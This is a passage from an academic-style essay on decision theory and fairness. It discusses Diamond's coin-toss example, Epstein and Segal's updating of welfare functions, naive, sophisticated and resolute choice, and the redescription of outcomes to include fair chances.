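bᵢ* = [bᵢ + 2α Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ(q)] / (1 − α),

where uⱼ(q) is the utility that person j would have expected in the lost branch. The new function satisfies the same four conditions, so society can update it again after the next lottery.

The formula is easier to understand for two people and the Nash product. Apart from a constant, the updated function is then

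W* = (u₁ + k·u₁(q)) × (u₂ + k·u₂(q)), with k = α/(1 − α).

Each person's total includes a credit for what the lost branch would have given them. After a fair toss k is 1, so Ben, who would have had the treat on tails, has a credit of 1, and Abby has a credit of 0.25. When the two totals are multiplied, an extra unit of utility for one person raises the product by the other person's total. Since Ben has the larger credit, a unit for Abby now adds more than a unit for Ben.

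Epstein and Segal show that this holds for their whole symmetric family. Unless society is utilitarian, someone whom the lost lottery favored gets less weight afterwards. The mother reduces Ben's weight only because of what he would have received if he had won, not to punish him for losing. The two children still count equally over the whole gamble.

Epstein and Segal illustrate the updating with two people who must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money, which can be divided between them. A person with x units of health and y units of money has a utility of 10x + f(y), where f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 3, so the second unit of money adds less than the first. Society ranks plans by u₁ × u₂, the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a fair coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility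 of ½ × 12 + ½ × 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

Person 1 wins the health, and society has not yet paid out the money. If society applies the original function again, splitting the money evenly scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to person 2 scores 10 × 3 = 30. Society would then abandon its plan and compensate the loser.

To update the function, society looks at the branch in which person 2 won. There, person 1 would have had a utility of 2 and person 2 would have had 12. The new function is

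W* = u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂.

| Division of the money | Utilities | Original function | Updated function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | 12 and 2 | 24 | 24 + 144 + 4 = 172 |
| Both units to the loser | 10 and 3 | 30 | 30 + 120 + 6 = 156 |

The even split scores highest, as planned. Giving both units to the winner would score 156, the same as giving both to the loser, so society has no more reason to favor the loser than the winner.

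The original function is the reason person 2 ends up with a sixth of person 1's utility and gets no help, a result some readers will find harsh. At the start, society could have planned to give all the money to whoever lost the toss, but each person's expected utility would then have been 6.5, for a product of 42.25 instead of 49. A society that wants to look after losers needs a function that ranks such a plan first. Under Machina's rule, it would then carry that plan out.

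### Why not toss again?

Epstein and Segal trace the threat of endless tossing to the assumption that the decision maker evaluates the problem afresh after each toss. She tosses at first because the children have equal claims. After Abby has won, their claims are no longer equal, so the reason for tossing is gone.

This can be shown precisely from the axioms, without specifying utilities. Tossing again only on heads gives Ben a ¾ chance and Abby a ¼ chance, which is worse than one fair toss because the even mixture is better than every other mixture. Any second draw that gave Ben some chance would be worse for the same reason. Epstein and Segal add that a government would probably lose credibility if it went back on its lotteries, which even a consequentialist can accept as a reason to honor them.

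The mother may still toss a second time if she planned to do so whichever way the first coin landed. Suppose she had decided to let only the second toss count. She would then have tossed again after tails too, so stopping after heads would give Abby a three-quarters chance overall, and Machina's rule therefore requires the second toss. What the mother should do after heads depends on what she would have done after tails. Only she knows that for sure, so she has good reason to announce the procedure before she tosses.

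### The comparison with sunk costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, object that people who stay consistent in this way end up honoring sunk costs, which economics students learn to ignore. Al-Najjar and Weinstein direct this objection at people who dislike unknown probabilities, like Hill's investor, but it applies to anyone who lets the past affect a choice.

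Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, contains the example. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A cautious person values each bet at its lowest expected payoff across the possible mixes of colors. She will learn whether a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, and if it isn't, she will bet on black or red for a prize of 10. Beforehand, she can pay a fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow.

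If she pays nothing, her best plan is to bet on black, which wins a third of the time and is worth 3.33. A bet on red is worth 0, as there may be no red balls. If she pays a fee of 3 and plans to bet on red, she wins on red or yellow with probability two thirds, and the plan is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, so she pays and later bets on red. If the fee were 4, she would keep her money and bet on black. She bets on red in one case and black in the other, although in both she knows only that the ball is not yellow when she bets, and the payoffs still available differ only by a fee that she can't get back.

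In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that the fee doesn't cause this. With no fee, she would still bet on red in the branch where yellow would have paid 10, and on black in the branch where it would have paid nothing. The fee only determines which branch she enters. Her later choice depends on the prize she would have won on yellow, and Siniscalchi points out that such dependence is the whole purpose of the approach, as it is of Machina's.

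He is right about the cause, although a critic who thinks that only the future matters will object to counting a lost prize as much as to counting a lost fee. The comparison with ordinary sunk costs is still misleading. Someone might buy a theater ticket intending to stay at home if she falls ill, then fall ill and go anyway because the ticket was expensive. She has abandoned her best plan, which Machina's rule would have required her to keep. The mother keeps to her best plan when she refuses to toss again.

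Siniscalchi raises a separate worry about unknown probabilities. In his example, an urn of 90 balls has 30 black balls and at most 30 red ones, and a cautious person again learns that the ball is not yellow before she bets on black or red. If yellow would have paid nothing, her best plan is to bet on black. If yellow would have paid the same prize, betting on red is also one of her best plans. A leading rule for updating in such cases gets her to carry out that plan by discarding every possible composition except the one with equal numbers of each color. She then acts as if she knew how many red balls there are, although she has the same information as when yellow pays nothing. Siniscalchi calls this "a high price to pay in exchange for dynamic consistency". He also says that the problem cannot arise when the probabilities are given, so it does not affect the example of the mother's coin.

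### Nature's lottery

If past chances count, the mother may have overlooked a lottery the children have already had. Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, asks why an official lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Chance decided which child was born first, so the mother could give every treat to the elder and claim that both had an equal chance of being the elder.

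Harsanyi supports the objection with a thought experiment in which genetic engineers could randomly redistribute people's genes. Few of us think that a government would improve on nature by doing so, yet Diamond's preference for lotteries seems to recommend it. Epstein and Segal reply that it does not if society has taken nature's draw into account. Before birth, society is indifferent about who gets which genes, and the best way to assign them is a lottery, which nature's draw provides. Afterwards, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, and a second draw would be worse, as it is for Abby and Ben. Epstein and Segal also note that a utilitarian would be indifferent about redistributing the genes, which is a stranger conclusion than theirs.

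They say the same about a case in which transplants are free and carry no risk, and when someone's kidney fails, the government can pick a healthy citizen at random and force the two to swap kidneys. The utilitarian is again indifferent. A society that evaluates the swap from a point before anyone fell ill, and counts the illness as a lottery that has already taken place, prefers to leave the healthy citizen alone.

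Military service is less straightforward. One of two people must go to war, and they differ only in eye color, one green and the other blue. A law that always drafts the green-eyed person is also a lottery when seen from before birth. Epstein and Segal answer that randomization preference applies only where society is indifferent about whom to draft. A society that is indifferent now should hold a lottery now. But if a dynamically consistent society has long had the eye-color law, it is not indifferent and should follow the law.

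This answer is consistent, but it assumes an answer to Harsanyi's question. Epstein and Segal acknowledge that their model does not determine whether society is indifferent. They also cite the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, to put people with equal rights "upon an equal footing". Holmes could have replied that chance had already decided where everyone was sitting. Most people would reject that excuse, but Machina's rule does not explain why.

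Counting past chances does explain why society needn't accept every outcome of natural chance. The argument about genes and kidneys assumes that everyone began with equal prospects. Suppose instead that the mother's coin was biased, giving Abby a three-quarters chance of winning, and Abby won. Ben had only a one-quarter chance, so the mother's best choice is to draw again and give him a one-third chance, which makes his overall chance ¼ + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. Likewise, if some people were always more likely to fall ill, counting past chances is a reason to help them.

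### When does the counting start?

Epstein and Segal's updating formula requires a starting time and a set of weights for that time. Given these, the history of lotteries determines society's weights at every later date. But the model does not specify the starting time, and different starting times can lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose the mother planned to toss a coin separately for each week's treat, and Ben won last week. She ranks her options by the product of the children's expected numbers of treats. If she calculates those expectations from today, Ben already has one treat and Abby has none. Giving this week's treat to Abby leaves them with one each, for a product of 1, while a toss gives expectations of 1.5 and 0.5, for a product of 0.75. So she gives it to Abby instead of tossing as planned.

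If she counts from last week, she must include the branch in which Abby won the first toss. She then tosses again, because another toss gives each child one expected treat over the two weeks, for a product of 1. Giving the treat to Abby would raise Abby's expectation to 1.25 and lower Ben's to 0.75, for a product of about 0.94.

Neither mother is inconsistent. Machina's rule forbids moving the starting time after the decision has begun. The society that gave all its money to the loser did this when it applied the original function after the toss, and Ben asks his mother to do the same. He would be right if she had started counting only after the coin landed. If she starts before the children were born, almost any advantage could be treated as the result of an old lottery. The natural time to start is when the children's equal claims to this treat arose, but choosing that time is a judgment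 about what she owes them, which comes from outside the theory.

Starting too early also weakens the preference that the rule was meant to protect. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, prove that if a person follows Machina's rule and has differentiable preferences, those preferences come arbitrarily close to expected utility after a sufficiently unlikely event. The branches that did not occur then make up nearly all of the gamble, so her remaining options can change its overall value only slightly, and any smooth function is almost a straight line over such a small range.

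The geometric rule shows how large this effect can be. If the mother starts counting chances on the day the treat appears, she will accept up to a one-in-three risk of losing it in order to toss the coin. Suppose she starts earlier instead, when there was only a one-in-a-hundred chance that this dilemma would arise, and each child had an expected utility of 0.625 otherwise. An outright gift now scores 0.62499 and a toss 0.625, and the greatest risk she will accept falls to about three in a thousand.

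## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Machina's rule specifies how the mother should value her options after the toss, but she may not value them that way. Once Abby has won, the mother may prefer another toss to following her plan. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of handling such a change of mind. Two of them, naive and sophisticated choice, come from work on people whose tastes change over time, in problems without gambling.

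### Three ways to handle a change of mind

In 1955 Robert Strotz studied a consumer who makes the spending plan that looks best today but will want to revise it later, even if nothing unexpected happens. She may overlook this conflict, start the plan and then abandon it. Or she may foresee the conflict, rule out the plans she knows she won't follow, and choose the best of the rest. Peter Hammond called the second strategy sophisticated choice in 1976 and illustrated the problem with an example that Lotito retells. A man is considering trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has started, though, he will prefer to continue.

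- A naive chooser adopts the best plan without asking whether he will keep to it. He starts taking the drug, fully intending to stop, and becomes an addict.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and adopts the best plan that he will actually carry out. He never starts.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even where he would choose differently if he came to the decision fresh. He takes the drug for a while and stops.

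McClennen added the resolute chooser to the theory in his 1990 book. Addiction is a hard case for resolute choice, since most people would put little trust in an addict's plan to stop.

Many writers call the naive chooser "myopic", but Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, distinguishes the two. His myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one she would ever make, while his naive chooser compares complete plans but does not check whether she will stick to the one she prefers.

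Edi Karni and Zvi Safra modeled sophisticated choice formally, under the name behavioral consistency. They treat a person as a team with one member at each choice node, who controls only the choice made there. The sophisticated plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium of the game among the members, so each member's choice is best given what the later ones will do, even at nodes that nobody will reach. Karni and Safra describe a plan that a later member would abandon as "self-deceiving". However, Valentino Dardanoni constructed a game of this kind in which some members prefer the result of naive choice to that of sophisticated choice, and none likes it less.

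### Three mothers and one coin

In the original story, a sophisticated mother can always toss again, so she has no last choice from which to reason backward. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid this problem in their three-person case, discussed earlier, in which the mother can give Cleo a whole treat or toss a coin to decide whether Abby or Ben gets a treat minus a crumb. She can toss only once, and after the toss she can still change her mind and give Cleo the whole treat.

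Suppose a child has a utility of 1 with the whole treat, 0.98 with the smaller one and 0.25 with nothing. By the geometric rule, giving the treat to Cleo scores 0.397, while tossing the coin and honoring the result scores 0.456. But after the toss, a mother who considers only what can still happen now prefers giving Cleo the whole treat, which scores 0.397, to giving the winner the smaller one, which scores 0.394.

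| Mother | At the start | After the toss | Chances for Abby, Ben and Cleo | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Tosses, meaning to honor the result | Gives the treat to Cleo | 0, 0, 1 | 0.397 |
| Sophisticated | Gives the treat to Cleo | No toss | 0, 0, 1 | 0.397 |
| Resolute | Tosses, meaning to honor the result | Gives the treat to the winner | ½, ½, 0 | 0.456 |

The naive mother's coin toss has no effect on who gets the treat, so the children fare exactly as they do with the sophisticated mother. If tossing the coin took money or effort, she would have wasted it.

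The sophisticated mother avoids that mistake but gives up on fairness. Bradley and Stefánsson find this too pessimistic, because people routinely use coins to treat each other fairly, even though they could reconsider after the toss. They also give the mother a reason to honor the result. If a chance is worth having for its own sake, the toss benefits both Abby and Ben however it lands, and giving the treat to Cleo afterwards would take that benefit away.

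Bradley and Stefánsson compare only these two plans, but the mother has a slightly better one. She can give the whole treat to Cleo on heads and the smaller one to Ben on tails. This plan also gives two children an even chance but loses the crumb only half the time, so it scores 0.458. The comparison between the three mothers stays the same. After tails, the naive mother would again rather give the treat to Cleo, and the sophisticated mother knows this about herself, so only the resolute mother can use the better plan.

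### McClennen's argument from results

McClennen argues that resolute choice gets people more of what they want. His example is based on a choice pattern that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described. A woman prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. She also prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400, and would still prefer it if the other gamble paid a dollar more in every outcome. These preferences violate independence because the second pair of options is equivalent to a 34 percent chance of facing the first pair.

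She can take the improved gamble now or wait. The gamble pays $2,401 with a probability of 34 percent and $1 otherwise. If she waits, she has a 66 percent chance of getting nothing and a 34 percent chance of reaching a choice between $2,400 for certain and the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500.

| Woman | What she does | What she faces overall |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waits, meaning to gamble, then takes the certain $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
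| Sophisticated | Takes the improved gamble now | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Waits, then gambles | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

The naive woman ends up with a gamble that is a dollar worse than the sophisticated woman's in every case. The resolute woman gets the gamble that all three ranked first. Since all three have the same preferences, McClennen concludes that the trouble comes from how the naive and sophisticated women choose, and that a person can keep her non-separable preferences and do well by her own standards.

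Unlike Etchart-Vincent, McClennen counts the sophisticated woman as dynamically consistent, because she carries out the plan she adopts. He says she instead violates normal-form/extensive-form coincidence, because she would pick a different plan if she could settle everything with a single choice at the start.

A critic can ask why her preferences at the start should be the ones that count. Teddy Seidenfeld holds that sophisticated choosers do nothing irrational, because the better course is not really available to them. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma traces the stalemate between Seidenfeld and McClennen to two standards. The first requires a person to do well by her preferences over the prospects still open to her when she acts, and the sophisticated woman always meets it. The second requires her to do well by her present preferences over the whole gambles that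 were available at the start, including risks that are now past. The resolute woman meets this standard, and Thoma reads Machina's remark about risks that a person has "borne" as an endorsement of it. Thoma finds no reason in instrumental rationality, the requirement to take good means to one's ends, to insist on both standards at once.

Both standards have drawbacks. If a person's ends include attitudes to gambles, almost any pattern of choice becomes hard to criticize. Thoma imagines tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, with the option of adding a little extra for free if the friend on the left wins. Someone who cares strongly enough about equal prospects might refuse the extra candy, although it would make one friend better off and nobody worse off.

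Resolute choice may also leave non-separable preferences with little effect on behavior, for a reason close to Border and Segal's. Suppose a woman dislikes risk enough to refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If she expects 100 such offers, a plan to accept them all has less than a one in two thousand chance of losing money overall. She will probably adopt that plan and, if she is resolute, accept each gamble when it comes, much as an expected utility maximizer would. Likewise, a mother who plans for 100 treats can let the children take turns instead of flipping a coin.

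### Does the resolute mother act against her preferences?

The description of the resolute chooser doesn't specify what she prefers when she acts. The mother may still prefer, all things considered, to give the treat to Cleo, but give it to Abby because she has committed herself. Or her plan may have changed her preferences, so that she now wants to give it to Abby.

McClennen's work supports both readings. Lotito says that McClennen's resolute agent keeps to the plan even when it requires a choice that the agent "disprefers", which suggests an internal commitment. But McClennen's formal conditions require only that the agent rank her options differently from how she would if the decision tree began at that point. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* likewise attributes to him the view that earlier deliberation produces a rule, which then shapes the person's later preferences.

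Machina's view belongs with the second reading. After heads, a mother who follows his rule prefers to give the treat to the winner, so she needs no willpower. Her preference depends on who would have had the treat on tails, not on the plan itself. She would have the same preference if she had made no plan and a stranger had tossed the coin on the same terms, leaving her to decide only after heads.

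### Why obey an earlier self?

On the first reading, the mother acts on a preference she no longer has. Critics call this being moved by the "dead hand of the past", because an old preference or plan does not seem to give her a reason to act if it no longer serves what she wants.

The philosopher David Gauthier offered a reply, which Thoma reconstructs in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). It starts from David Hume's story about two farmers. The first farmer's crop ripens before the second's, and both would do better by helping each other than by working alone. But once the first farmer has had help, he does best by not returning it. The second farmer foresees this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone. If the first farmer were the kind of person who keeps his word, he could sincerely assure the second that he would return the help, and so get it.

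Gauthier concludes that we should assess ways of deliberating by how well they serve a person's preferences. A single act is then rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it, even if another act would serve those preferences better at the time. He proposes that, when the time comes to act, a person should keep an assurance if doing so would leave her no worse off than if she had never given it.

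Gauthier's test can also apply to resolutions. Suppose a woman plans to watch one episode of a TV show in her coffee break, but knows that after one she will want a second. If she is a sophisticated chooser and would rather work than watch two, she does not start. If she instead resolves to stop after one, she can apply the test when the second episode tempts her. She still prefers having watched one to having watched none, so she should keep her resolution.

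Thoma objects that the viewer's preferences change, unlike the farmer's. After the first episode, the viewer prefers watching two episodes to watching one. By her preferences at that point, the best way of deliberating is one that lets her watch both, so there is no fixed standard by which Gauthier's strategy is best for her. Gauthier had doubts by 1997. He suggested that part of the reason to cooperate with other people is that we regard them as ends in themselves, and that nobody regards their earlier self this way. Thoma replies that this goes beyond instrumental rationality, on which Gauthier's argument was supposed to rest.

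The mother has a better case for resolve than the viewer, because her ranking of complete plans never changes. After heads, she still ranks tossing and honoring the result above giving the treat to Cleo outright. But Gauthier's test supports keeping the plan only if she uses that ranking. If she compares only the results, the test allows her to drop the plan, because without it Cleo would have had a whole treat, which she now prefers to a smaller one for Abby. The same happens in McClennen's example if one draw decides both gambles. A woman who reaches the later choice would certainly have $2,401 by now if she hadn't waited, and she prefers that to the gamble her plan requires. In both examples, the test supports resolve only for someone who already cares about past chances.

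### Can a person simply decide to be resolute?

Someone who wants to be resolute may not manage it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised 2025) recounts the usual illustration, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money will be in your account before the time comes to drink, and you may keep it even if you don't. Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but they know that tomorrow afternoon they will have nothing to gain by drinking it, so they find it hard to form the intention today.

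Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person can form the intention to drink the toxin and should then drink it. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers the worry about motivation by saying that the later self has an incentive to keep the resolve when resolute choice is best for the earlier and later selves taken together. This is plausible for the TV viewer, who enjoys her one episode only because she can rely on herself to stop. It is less plausible for a mother who, after the toss, considers only what can still happen, because giving the treat to Cleo gets her what she then wants most.

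The mother does have a reason that the toxin drinker lacks. The million stays in the bank whether or not the drinker drinks. But if the mother gives the treat to Cleo after heads, it is hard to argue that Abby ever had a chance of getting it, so the mother loses what she tossed the coin for.

According to the encyclopedia entry, philosophers remain divided about the toxin, and those who find it absurd to drink treat Gauthier's and McClennen's conclusion as evidence against the two philosophers' theories. Philosophers agree much more about Warren Quinn's self-torturer, a man attached to a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to go up by one. At the highest settings he would be in agony and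 would give back the money to return to zero. Most philosophers think he should stop at some intermediate setting, even though he would prefer to go one further.

A mother who always prefers one more toss is in a similar position, because each toss looks good to her but the whole series is a disaster. Michael Bratman argues that such people should make a plan and keep to it. In his theory, a plan creates some rational pressure to follow it as long as nothing is wrong with it, and a planner should also consider how she will see things at the end. Bratman at first concluded that rationality sometimes requires people to act against their present preferences. In work from 2014 and 2018, he suggests that they may instead be under pressure to change those preferences, which moves him from the first reading of resolve toward the second.

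Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are so important. Someone who surfs the web when she should be writing a memo must stop in time to finish it, but she need not choose the moment in advance. This advice would work for the self-torturer but not for the mother, because if she stops tossing whenever she feels like it, her choice of moment decides who gets the treat. To give the children even chances, she must fix a stopping point before she sees any results and keep to it.

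### Rabinowicz's wise choice

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) argues that foresight and resolve are compatible. They seem to conflict because each side makes an unnecessary assumption. Sophisticated choosers assume separability, so they expect to choose at every later node as if the tree began there. Resolute choosers assume that a plan in a tree is worth as much as it would be if a single choice at the start fixed the whole plan.

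A wise chooser predicts what she will do, as a sophisticated chooser does, but allows that adopting a plan may change what she later prefers. The mother tosses the coin if she expects that she will want to honor the result afterward, and gives the treat to Cleo at once if she knows from experience that she will give in. This is sensible advice for people who can keep only some of their resolutions, and following it never requires the mother to act against her preferences. But it leaves open whether she ought to be someone who honors tosses.

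Bradley and Stefánsson classify the mother they defend as a wise chooser because she foresees that keeping to the plan will be best when the time comes. They do not defend resolve in general. Someone who dislikes unknown probabilities, like Hill's investor, gains nothing lasting from having once faced known probabilities. If she kept to her plan after the probabilities had become unknown, she would therefore only be ignoring information she knew she would receive.

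### Gustafsson's case against resoluteness

Gustafsson gives the most detailed argument against resolute choice. He defends expected utility theory with money pumps, situations in which a person's preferences lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free. Suppose a woman has job A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She knows that she will receive up to three offers. First, she can pay a small fee to keep A and receive no more offers. If she declines, she can swap A for B. If she declines that too, she can swap A for C.

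A sophisticated chooser reasons backward. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between ending up with B and paying to keep A, and she pays. A resolute chooser turns down all three offers and keeps A for free. If she can do this rationally, the money pump does not show that her preferences are irrational.

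Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of how she could manage it, and he rejects each as an answer to money pumps.

1. She follows the plan although she prefers, all things considered, to abandon it. Gustafsson holds that this is irrational, because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. A defender might point out that keeping to the plan gives her more than she would have had without one. But that is no longer the choice she faces, since at the last offer her alternative to A is C, which she prefers.
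2. Adopting the plan changes her preferences. Then she escapes only by giving up the preferences she began with, which suggests that something was wrong with them. The power to change them is also an extra option that the original problem did not include, and if it were costly enough, she would not use it.
3. Adopting the plan makes her unable to abandon it. This is implausible as an account of what people can do, and it too adds an option to the problem.
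4. She has a second-order preference for being steadfast. If this preference is strong enough to decide what she does, it is already part of her overall preferences, and she needs no second level.
5. She cares about keeping to her plans, so the outcomes differ according to whether she has kept to them. Gustafsson replies that the bare fact of having made a plan gives her no reason to keep it. If she says instead that she doesn't want to be someone who paid for what she could have had for free, she is honoring a sunk cost.
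6. She keeps to the plan unless she prefers not to. This never requires her to act against a preference, but it does not help her here, because at the last offer she does prefer to swap.

Anyone who understands resolve as acting against one's overall preference will find the first argument hard to answer. The second is less effective against Machina, because the mother in his example does not replace her preferences. She ranks whole gambles the same way before and after the toss, and her ranking of the remaining options follows from that. Gustafsson would presumably answer that she still lets branches she can no longer reach affect her choice, which his theory rules out.

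As Gustafsson acknowledges, the fifth argument depends on a judgment about what it is rational to care about. His judgment is easier to accept for plans than for fairness. In a footnote on Machina's story, he agrees that it seems rational for the mother to give Abby the treat after Abby wins the toss. He explains this by treating Abby getting the treat fairly and Abby getting it unfairly as different outcomes. So on his view the mother can honor the toss without being resolute, provided that how a child came to have the treat counts as part of the outcome.

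## Counting the fair chance as part of the outcome

The simplest defense of the mother, which Gustafsson's footnote points to, is that she never violated independence. The argument against her depends on the toss being a mixture of two outright gifts. It fails if "Abby gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abby gets the treat by decree" are different outcomes, because the toss is then not a mixture of those gifts.

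### The table with finer outcomes

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Abby | Abby, by decree | Abby, by decree |
| Give it to Ben | Ben, by decree | Ben, by decree |
| Toss the coin | Abby, after a fair toss | Ben, after a fair toss |

Independence still requires the mother to be indifferent between either decree and an even mixture of the two, but the toss in the bottom row is not that mixture. If she would rather give the treat fairly than by decree, the toss is better in both columns, so event dominance now requires her to toss.

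She also maximizes expected utility if each ending of a plan is described by who gets the treat and what chances the plan gave each child. Let V(p) be the geometric score of a plan p, and let every ending of p have utility V(p). The plan's expected utility is then also V(p). With the earlier numbers, an ending by decree has a utility of 0.5 and an ending after one fair toss has a utility of 0.625.

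Consequentialism holds too. After heads, the mother can bring about "Abby, after a fair toss", worth 0.625, or toss again and bring about an ending in which Ben had a three-quarters chance, worth 0.596. She can therefore honor the result while considering only what may still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this formally satisfies consequentialism, but they suspect that it violates the idea behind it, since the descriptions of the outcomes include facts about the past.

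The finer outcomes also cause a technical problem. Expected utility theory assumes that people can rank every lottery over the outcomes, but some of these lotteries make no sense. For example, one lottery gives "Abby, after a fair toss" for certain, but if Abby was certain to get the treat, the toss was not fair.

### Which differences may count?

John Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argued that utilitarianism cannot adequately explain when fairness requires a lottery. On his own account, which *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses, fairness requires treating equal claims equally, but it does not require satisfying them. If the mother throws the treat away, she is perfectly fair to both children, and the objection is that she wastes the treat. A coin toss avoids the waste and still treats the children equally in one respect, because each gets the same chance. Broome regards the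 loser's chance as a surrogate for satisfying the claim.

If passing Ben over without a chance wrongs him, there is good reason to include that wrong in the description of the outcome. Including it may even reconcile the toss with Harsanyi's theorem. If the wrong lowers Ben's utility by 0.1, for example, the children's utilities add up to 1.15 after a decree in Abby's favor and 1.25 after a toss, so a utilitarian would toss the coin too.

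Redescription accommodates too many preferences. The calculation with V(p) does not depend on the geometric rule, so the same labels would also turn a mother who cares about fair chances only on Tuesdays into an expected utility maximizer. *Time, Hope, and Independence* (Faria, 2016) recounts the economist Paul Samuelson's 1952 complaint that if he met every counterexample by describing outcomes more finely, his theories would be "irrefutable and meaningless". The psychologist Amos Tversky added in 1975 that such a theory would also give no guidance about what people ought to do.

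In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome responds by restricting redescription. A theorist should treat two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a way that would justify preferring one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference between them. A difference in fairness can justify a preference, but a difference in the day of the week cannot, unless there is some further reason to care about the day.

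This restores some content to the axioms, but only for someone willing to judge which preferences are reasonable. Many decision theorists would rather not, and follow what Broome calls moderate Humeanism in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1999), the view that no single preference is irrational but some patterns of preferences are. Broome argues that this view is untenable, because a person who may draw any distinction she likes can explain away any forbidden pattern. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate Humean on the ground that decision theory assumes a description captures everything relevant to the agent. That is a fair description of how theorists work, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Ben and his mother, who disagree about what is relevant.

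Another objection, from James Dreier, is that a good reason for a preference may not be the agent's own reason. A mother who tosses coins only because she enjoys it does not value fairness just because another mother would. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find this compelling. They would rather distinguish outcomes by the agent's actual preferences and use Broome's test when nobody can find out what those are. We can try to learn the mother's preferences by asking whether she would toss the coin in secret.

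Baccelli and Mongin also think a redescription should make the axiom require the puzzling choice, not just stop the axiom from applying. They do not discuss Diamond's example, but the mother's new table seems to meet this standard, since event dominance requires the toss once she prefers fair endings. This is a modest success, however, because her preference for fair endings is hard to distinguish from the preference for tossing that it is supposed to explain.

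### Chances with a value of their own

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, offer an independent reason for including chances in outcomes. They reject "chance neutrality", the view that once you know whether something happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. In one of their examples, Bob's father announces that he will give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged. He is satisfied when his father decides to toss a coin for it instead. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that even if Bob really wants fair treatment, having the chance is part of being treated fairly and not just a means to it.

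They also give a formal argument:

1. The value of a lottery is the average value of winning each prize from that lottery, weighted by how likely the person thinks each prize is.
2. Someone who knows the objective chances should match her degrees of belief to them. David Lewis called this the Principal Principle.
3. By chance neutrality, winning a prize from this lottery is worth the same as having the prize.

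Together, these premises imply that a lottery's value is the sum of its prizes' values, each multiplied by its chance. Stefánsson and Bradley call this linearity. Matthew Rabin proved that, under linearity, a person who at every level of wealth refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. That seems absurd, so Stefánsson and Bradley reject linearity, keeping the first two premises and giving up chance neutrality.

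Theories that replace probabilities with decision weights, such as Lara Buchak's, avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise. Rabin's theorem therefore gives people a reason to doubt linearity, but not necessarily a reason to value chances for their own sake. The argument for valuing them that way has to rely more on Bob's case.

Stefánsson and Bradley hypothesize that chances of many goods have diminishing marginal value, so half a chance of the treat is worth more than half as much as the treat. Suppose a chance c is worth √c. An outright gift is then worth 1, while two half-chances are worth about 0.71 each, or 1.41 together. The mother can therefore add up the value of what each child gets and still prefer the toss. She must also prefer a fair coin to a weighted one, since chances of two thirds and one third are worth only 1.39 together. Stefánsson and Bradley call their approach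 a principled application of Broome's strategy, because it adds only chances to the outcomes.

The hypothesis also underlies Bradley and Stefánsson's explanation of why a mother who has tossed a coin to decide whether Abby or Ben gets a treat should not then give it to Cleo. They say that ignoring the result would "relinquish or destroy" the benefit she has conferred. This is puzzling if taken literally, because they define a chance as an objective probability, and Abby's probability of getting the treat while the coin was in the air depended on how reliable her mother was then. If her mother was 90 percent likely to honor the toss, Abby had a 45 percent chance, and breaking the promise afterwards cannot reduce it. The claim makes more sense if the benefit is taking part in a fair procedure, which isn't complete until the winner has the treat, but that would mean the procedure has value,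 not just the chance.

### Ellsberg's and Allais's cases

In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley (2014) uses the diminishing value of chances to explain both the appeal of lotteries and the preference for known probabilities. But Bradley and Stefánsson do not think a benefit from past chances helps the investor in Hill's example, who knows only that the chance of regular performance is one third.

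Once she learns that performance was not bad, the chance of "regular" could be anything from one third to one, and the chance of "good" anything from zero to two thirds, so she has no known chances left to protect.

There is nothing to protect in the case of the Allais preferences either, because the safe million still removes both regret and risk when the person comes to choose.

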